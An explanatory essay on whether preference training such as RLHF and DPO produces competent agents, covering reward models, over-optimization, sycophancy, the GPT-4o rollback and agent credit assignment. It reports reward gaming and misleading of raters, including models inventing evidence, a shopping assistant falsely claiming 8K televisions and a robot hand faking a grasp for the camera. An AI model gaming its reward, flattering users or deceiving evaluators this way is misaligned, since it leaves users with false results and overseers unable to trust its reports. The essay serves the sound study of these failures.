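# Does training on human preferences produce competent autonomous agents?

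## What preference training is and what an agent has to do

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token (a word or a fragment of a word) is to come next in a passage, and it writes by adding one token after another. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train a model to predict text, then turn it into a chat assistant with further training. Preference training is the part of this further training that rewards the model for outputs that human raters, or AI models standing in for them, prefer. A rater is a person who compares or scores outputs to produce training data. Approval means a favourable judgement by a rater or a user, whether or not the output is correct.

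Developers now want the same models to carry out tasks as well as hold conversations. An agent is a model that repeatedly acts through tools, reads the result and chooses its next action until it stops. Training a model to write replies people like may not teach it to finish tasks, since a model could please every reader and still be unable to fix a program. However, the habits raters reward, such as reading instructions closely, could be most of what an agent needs.

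### From predicting text to earning approval

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built several open models, says in the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that it usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and documents. Throughout pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next token. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is poor at conversation. Lambert's example is the untuned version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, which continued the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

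Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. People write prompts with good answers, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers just as it predicted web text. Afterwards the model tends to answer a question instead of continuing it. But somebody has to write every example, and for many tasks people can recognise a good output far more easily than they can produce one or define one in code. Lambert gives the example of backflips, where most people can pick the better of two but a formula for a good one is hard to write.

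Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that difference. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the version that became the field's template in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model at the time. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts.

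Next came the comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts the researchers sampled several replies to the same prompt and asked a contractor to rank them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this is an economical way of collecting judgements. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. The numbers get their meaning from a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

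P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have the same score, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 0.73, so a rater would prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made, whether or not the replies they preferred were correct. The formula uses probabilities because raters differ. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which matches the figure above only by coincidence.

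Optimization is the last step. The model receives a prompt, here one of about 31,000 without any human labels, and writes a reply. The reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this would push the score as high as it could go, so the objective contains a brake:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

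Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model in training has drifted from the frozen copy. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over replies written by the model in training. Suppose that model writes a certain reply eight times as often as the frozen copy would. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so if β is 0.1, the penalty lowers that reply's reward by about 0.2 points. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

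The penalty is there mainly because the reward model is only an estimate. It learned from replies that resembled the starting model's, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model's scores are accurate only for similar replies. For less similar replies, some scores will be too high by accident, and an optimizer will find those replies. The paper adds that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it a model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

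In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters preferred the outputs of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This was a large gain for a modest amount of human labour. It was measured mainly by which reply raters preferred, the same kind of judgment used to train the model.

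### Direct preference optimization and AI feedback

RLHF in this form is laborious because the developer has to train several models, sample fresh replies throughout training and keep an often unstable procedure under control. Rafailov and colleagues avoided most of this work with direct preference optimization (DPO). The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best model writes each reply with a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that equation for the reward and substituting the result into the preference formula cancels the part that is hard to compute and removes the need for a separate reward model. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the biggest adjustments where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong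 order. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF for controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert, who has used DPO for several models, is a little more reserved and credits it with about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost.

In the exact solution, preference training multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a reply about seven times as frequent relative to other replies. A reply that the starting model wrote one time in twenty becomes common, but one that it wrote one time in a million remains very rare.

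Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained Anthropic's assistant to be harmless by using a model's judgements of harm instead of human labels. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles in plain language. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, several times over. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model read pairs of replies and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as before. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models at least as harmless as those trained on human labels.

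Judgements like these, which a language model makes in place of human raters, are called AI feedback. AI feedback changes who makes the comparisons but not the rest of the training, so a model that learns from it is still learning to be preferred. According to Lambert, much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF now comes from AI models.

### What an agent has to do

A developer whose program fails one of its automated tests might ask an agent to fix the program and report back. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Here, the tools let the agent read files, edit them and run commands.

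The agent runs the tests and reads the error message. It opens the file the message points to, changes a line and runs the tests again. The test that had failed now passes, but two others fail, so the agent undoes the change and looks for the cause elsewhere. After perhaps thirty such actions, it stops and writes its report. The trajectory is the whole record of the run, including every observation, every action and the final report.

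Ouyang and colleagues' training involved very little of this. The model wrote one reply to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The reply had no effect on what the model faced next. An agent's actions do affect what it faces next, and a bad edit at the fourth step may stay hidden until the twentieth. Lambert makes the same distinction more formally. In classical reinforcement learning, each action changes the state of the environment, whereas RLHF has only prompts from a dataset and one reward per reply. The tasks were also different from an agent's, since nearly half the prompts used for the reward model asked it to generate text, and open questions, brainstorming and chat made up about another third.

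On a reasonable reading, an agent is competent if it finishes the task, does so reliably, and stays within what the user asked for.

Finishing the task means the program works, including in cases the tests don't cover, and the report is true. The report matters because the developer asked for one, and it may be the only part of the trajectory she reads. An agent that falsely reports fixing the fault has arguably done worse than one that gives up and says so.

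*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines reliability as the capacity to perform intended functions "accurately, consistently, and robustly", especially when conditions differ from those of training. One good run is weak evidence of that. If the developer gives ten separate repairs to an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, the agent has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

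An agent has to stay within what the user asked, which rules out some methods that would work. For example, it might get the program running by upgrading a shared library that other programs depend on, or by using a password it found in a settings file. Avoiding such methods is part of competence, even if it could also be classed as safety, because a developer who gets a working program but finds another one broken did not get what she wanted. Developers of agents test for this alongside everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's current flagship model, covers unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and the circumvention of controls. OpenAI also ran the model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, where it received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor. This comparison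 does not give a failure rate for either model.

### Sufficient, helpful or harmful

Whether preference training "works" for agents is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

To test whether preference training is sufficient, one would take a pre-trained model, give it only supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and see whether it can repair the developer's program. To test whether preference training helps, one would compare two agents that differ only in whether they had it, whatever other training they share. The same comparison can test for harm, but one has to look for particular things that got worse. Help and harm can easily occur together. Preference training might make an agent much better at working out what the developer meant by a vague instruction, but also more inclined to send her an overly optimistic report.

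The best agents on the market are very capable, and the companies that built them use preference training, but they also use many other methods, so their success doesn't show what preference training contributes. In Lambert's rough chronology, open developers relied on supervised fine-tuning in 2023 and on DPO in 2024. In 2025 they moved to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its result passes a check, such as a test, and in 2026 to reinforcement learning over many turns of agent work. Lambert says human preferences are still part of the process but no longer the main focus.

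The leading companies' disclosures are consistent with this, but they give little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as an advance on its predecessor in agentic coding, computer use and long pieces of knowledge work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material, which may also include conversations that users rated with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-6 Astra to reason, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says it worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. Neither summary states how much of the reward came from preferences.

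*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an open research recipe, uses a mixture of rewards to train agents that search for sources and write research reports. An AI judge (a language model that scores another model's output or run) checks each report against a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted average is the main reward. The recipe adds smaller rewards for keeping to the expected format, for the quality of the citations and for making enough use of the search tools. If the finished agent is good at research, attributing that to any one of these rewards would require a further experiment that removes it.

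The same goes for the agent that repairs the developer's program. Its success doesn't show that preference training was sufficient, because the agent also learned from tests and other checks. Nobody has run the same agent without preference training, so we also can't tell whether that training helped or harmed it. Rewarding it for pleasing people might have made it less capable, or less candid in its report.

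## What a rater's approval measures

Preference training rewards answers that raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of wrong answers. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized reward models on these grounds, calling a reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024). It gives high scores to the kinds of replies that raters tend to like, whether or not they solve the problem.

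AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played games against itself and learned from whether it won. Karpathy imagined instead training it the way developers train chat models, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, and AlphaGo would learn to reach the kind they liked.

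He expected this to fail for two reasons. A position can look good to people and still lose the game. The optimizer will also find strange positions that the reward model overrates, the weakness that the KL penalty guards against in RLHF. The full post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, gives an example from language models. After too much training, a model may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score that answer highly. Developers therefore stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

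Karpathy still thought RLHF was useful overall, mainly because judging a poem or one of Lambert's backflips is easier than producing one. His analogy with Go also fits some tasks better than others. Go has a winner, but the only test of a joke is whether people like it, so approval is close to the real goal for jokes. Repairing a program is much more like Go. Karpathy's claim that nobody had convincingly run reinforcement learning on real outcomes at scale in an open domain is now out of date, since developers have made outcome-based training a standard step.

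### How a less accurate model can win

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, whichever model wrote them. Model A is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 20% of its errors. Model B is right 55% of the time, but its errors are more persuasive, and raters approve half of them.

Approval of A = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%

Approval of B = 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.495 + 0.225 = 72%

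Training on approval selects B over A. Anyone who relies on approved answers is worse off as a result, because about 31% of B's approved answers are wrong, compared with 13% of A's.

More generally, if c is the share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers that raters approve and f the share of errors that they approve, then:

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

One extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by t − f points, which is 0.7 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B. One extra point of f, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, raises approval by 1 − c points, which is 0.45 for Model B. Per point, making errors more convincing therefore raises Model B's approval slightly more than making fewer of them.

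If raters caught every error, f would be zero and approval would rank the two models correctly. B's advantage disappears once raters approve fewer than about 28% of its errors. How much this matters in practice therefore depends on how many errors raters miss and whether training increases that number.

### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automated tests each, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

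The researchers fine-tuned small open models (7 billion parameters) on example answers, then trained them further with RLHF. For the reading test, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in. A pilot study had shown that people checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The stand-in's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

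People then judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the reading test, 35 experienced English readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
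| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column shows the false positive rate (f in the formula above) on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 18 to 24 points. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

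The raters' comments suggest how this happened. On the reading test, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so raters relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

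Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a reward for true correctness only. Correctness rose this time, and false positives increased far less. On programming, raters' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the same reinforcement learning misled people much less with a better reward. The reading result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the models argued badly and many raters answered that they were unsure.

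### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast serious doubt on the original finding. They examined the code and found that the reading setup gave the models very little chance to learn the correct answers. The software cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which left about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

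Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings, the reading test with the general reward model. This time they supplied the full stories, used a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had ended at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. So most of the improvement came from giving the model and the reward model the evidence.

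Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they didn't retrain the programming models or the models that used the task-specific reward. The programming task has a milder version of the same flaw, since the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team regards the missing information as part of the design, because real raters often can't consult everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention that information was missing.

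The reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence about the narrower case where the reward does not depend on the truth at all, so training can only make the model sound more convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

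### What a few minutes allow

Three minutes is too little time to read a 5,000-token passage in this reading test. The passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so a rater has to skim or search for a phrase. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. People can evidently answer these questions, and much of the gap between approval and correctness depends on how much checking a developer pays for.

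In the worked example, more checking lowers f, so raters approve fewer errors and each point of accuracy raises the model's approval by more. Wen and colleagues gave every rater on a task the same time limit, so their study can't show how many extra minutes would be enough. They note that many of the ratings that companies collect come from anonymous users who spend about a minute.

Larger tasks also take longer to check. A rater can verify a date in seconds, but finding out whether an agent's thirty-step repair broke another program may require running both programs for a while.

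### Pushing a reward model too far

In the worked example, approval came directly from the raters. In practice, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' approval, and the optimizer maximizes the reward model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the large one. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked both scores. The smaller reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This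 is over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They described the curve with a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the reward model picks its favourite. There the formula was:

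gold score = d(α − βd)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they wear off. Each method has its own values for α and β. Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. Picking the best of about six replies gives a distance of 1 and a true gain of 0.75. Picking the best of about 150 gives a distance of 2 and a gain of 1, which is the peak. At 22,000 replies the distance is 3 and the gain is back to 0.75, even though the reward model's score for the winning reply is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

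Gao and colleagues' main explanation is the one Rafailov and colleagues gave for the penalty in RLHF, that the optimized replies stop resembling those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher even where the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, so ending training early would have worked about as well, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They expected collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes to help more. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of this add β·d·log k to the final gold score.

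Later work has mostly extended the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for direct preference optimization and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the existence of a peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, which a developer would want to know before paying for more.

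The gold reward model also has a limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its raters, but not the gap between the raters and the truth. Training against a reward model that copied raters perfectly would never cause over-optimization in this sense, but that reward model would still score Model B higher.

### Where sycophancy comes from

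Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is the best-studied behavior that researchers have traced to raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized for correct answers. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. Those models are now obsolete, but the paper's analysis of the cause is still useful.

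"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. No single feature shifted the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

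Optimization magnifies small preferences, including a six-point one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning a comparison corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the ratio of favoured replies to the other kind by about 11. This is a theoretical ceiling, since real training stops well short of the exact solution and other features of the replies can counteract the effect.

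Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common, but other forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so preferences can't be the whole explanation. However, a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it away, and Claude 2's did not.

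In a further test, the researchers compared replies to people who held one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeable reply usually lost to a correction that also explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by picking each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes; they were persuaded, much like the raters in the worked example.

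It is less clear how often real raters reward flattery that they recognize. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds that these researchers don't evaluate how people perceive the replies.

The most direct recent evidence on when sycophancy emerges in training comes from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the end of pre-training to release. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pre-training but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes supervised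 fine-tuning, so the result is consistent with assistant training causing this behaviour but does not show that preference training in particular is responsible. The paper also identifies a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so any single explanation seems doubtful.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, for this reason. It had finished releasing the update on April 25. Users found that the updated model flattered them, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

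OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

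Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Since the update was trained partly on user feedback, a good response from users was weak evidence that it was better.

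This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it is also OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new signal. User ratings may also be riskier than those of paid raters, because users are often judging a reply about themselves, while paid raters usually have instructions to follow and no personal stake. OpenAI's explanation is that other rewards had been restraining sycophancy until the new signal changed the balance, so the outcome depended on the whole mix of rewards.

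### Judging after the consequences

In all these cases, people judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is the underlying fault. A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. A model can therefore earn approval by making people too optimistic. They propose hindsight feedback, in which raters judge only after seeing the consequences.

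They tested it on a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the assistant. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scored 0.8.

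When the model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout while the customer's true score fell below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but this model claimed that two did. A customer who believed this would lose a point, whereas an honest answer would lead to no purchase and a score of 0.

For hindsight feedback, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw this before rating the assistant, so the assistant couldn't improve its rating by raising expectations that the simulated product then failed to meet. With this feedback, satisfaction and true score rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions was 8K. The method also worked for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. In a separate study with human participants, models trained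 this way gave people better results and left them more satisfied.

All the raters in training were simulated, and the tasks were unusually easy to simulate. A customer finds out whether a television has 8K resolution as soon as it arrives. The consequences of a program repair are harder to foresee. A simulator can show the rater that the program starts and passes its tests, but a bad repair may fail weeks later on an input the tests didn't cover.

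## Learning from preferences over many steps

If every step of a task has to be right, an agent that gets each one right with probability p finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. A rater who looked at single actions would hardly notice the difference between these two agents, since both are nearly always right.

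The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't undo any of them. Real agents often get a second chance, because a failing test tells them something is wrong. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes a share s of its errors before they do lasting harm:

chance of finishing = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − s))ⁿ

If the agent fixes half of its errors, it finishes 100 steps about 61% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it finishes 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and fixes none. But recovery takes extra steps, and some errors can't be fixed, such as deleting a database that had no backup.

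An agent also has to learn how to recover from mistakes. Expert examples contain few of them, so an agent that only imitates experts may face situations its training didn't cover after its first error. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the agent makes its own mistakes during training and gets feedback on what it does next.

### One verdict for many actions

A developer compares two repair runs and prefers the one that ended with a working program. The rejected run may have contained 29 sensible actions and one bad edit, but her preference doesn't identify the bad edit. Working out how much each action contributed to a result is called credit assignment.

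The crudest solution makes every action in the preferred run more likely and every action in the rejected run less likely. This can work because sensible actions are more common in good runs and the mistakes average out, but it takes a lot of data. A thirty-step run contains many actions that affect the outcome. If one of them raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 runs with that action and 200 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

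Having raters judge shorter segments of an agent's behavior makes credit assignment easier. But the rater then has to know whether the agent is making progress toward the goal, which is easy to see when a robot is learning to walk and much harder to see in the middle of a program repair.

### Robots and video games

The method behind RLHF was developed for agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true reward or score. The agents began with random behaviour and learned about the goal only from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long.

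The reward model scored each moment, and a clip's score was the sum over its moments. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit these sums to people's choices between clips. If people keep rejecting clips in which the robot falls over, the model can fit these choices only by giving low scores to the moments of falling. The reinforcement learning algorithm then maximized the predicted reward over much longer stretches than the second or two that people judged at a time, and so learned how to get from one good moment to the next.

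On eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved substantially on most games. In the racing game Enduro, they beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, they never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Raters needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, and on two of the robot tasks the rater was one of the researchers.

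The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward formula for backflips took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

Fresh feedback during training was important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned strange behaviour. In Pong, a simple tennis game, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned little about good play because the early clips came from an unskilled agent.

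The raters saw only video, so they couldn't see how much force a robot used. The researchers therefore removed the penalty for large forces that the standard versions of the robot tasks include. More troubling, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

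These experiments show that preferences alone can produce competent agents, at least where agents can easily get a lot of practice and a two-second clip usually shows whether they are doing well. In most office work, practice is harder to get and a clip that short usually doesn't show how well the agent is doing.

### Following instructions in a simulated house

Clips are hard to compare when they show different tasks. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with DeepMind's agents in a simulated 3D house. People asked the agents to do things, such as put a tissue roll on the bathtub, or to answer questions about the room. Two such sessions have little in common, so the researchers had raters compare moments within the same session.

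The raters watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint, together with the dialogue, and marked each moment when the agent made or lost progress towards the goal. For example, they gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the right object and a negative one when it wandered into the wrong room. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute session, and the dataset contained 5.1 million marks on roughly 365,000 sessions.

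From these marks the researchers trained a model that estimates U(t), how well the session has gone up to time t. A positive mark between two moments means that the later one should have the higher U, and a negative mark means the opposite. The reward for a single step is the change in U:

reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over a session, these rewards add up to the final U minus the initial U. If picking up the tissue roll raises U by 1 and dropping it lowers U by 1, an agent that does both repeatedly gains nothing. This spreads credit over the steps without rewarding the agent for repeatedly doing and undoing the same action.

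The agent had first learned by imitating people. Further imitation no longer helped it place one object next to another, but adding reinforcement learning from the marks roughly doubled its success rate. In live sessions, people judged it successful 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. This figure also measures human approval, but the judges could see whether the agent had completed a task, such as putting the tissue roll on the bathtub.

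Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on six scripted tasks where a program checked for success. These agents did well on those tasks but struggled with requests from real people. Agents trained on human judgements of a broad set of tasks handled such requests better, which is a point in favour of preference training.

The broader result came partly from the agents' earlier training to imitate people, and partly from sessions in the dataset where a second person took control whenever the agent was failing. The gains were larger for moving objects than for answering questions. Most of the reinforcement learning used a recording for the person's side of the session, so an agent that asked a clarifying question got no useful answer.

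The researchers acknowledge that marking progress may also teach an agent to avoid an action that raters usually mark as a step back, even when it is the only route to the goal. For example, a good program repair often breaks several tests before it fixes them. A rater who looks for visible progress could teach an agent to patch each error message separately without fixing the cause.

### Browsing the web

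In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied preference training to a language model that uses tools. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll, look for a phrase and quote passages. After up to 100 actions, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

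The model first learned the browser's commands from about 6,200 human demonstrations. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison took around ten minutes on average, for a total of roughly 3,600 hours. Contractors read each answer with its quoted passages and judged whether the passages supported its claims. They didn't have to do their own research or review the model's searches or the pages it had passed over.

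Credit assignment was coarse because the reward model gave only one score, at the end, for the answer and its references, and that score had to cover every search and click. The researchers noticed that the writing explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. They therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same passages after each browsing session, which roughly halved the number of sessions needed.

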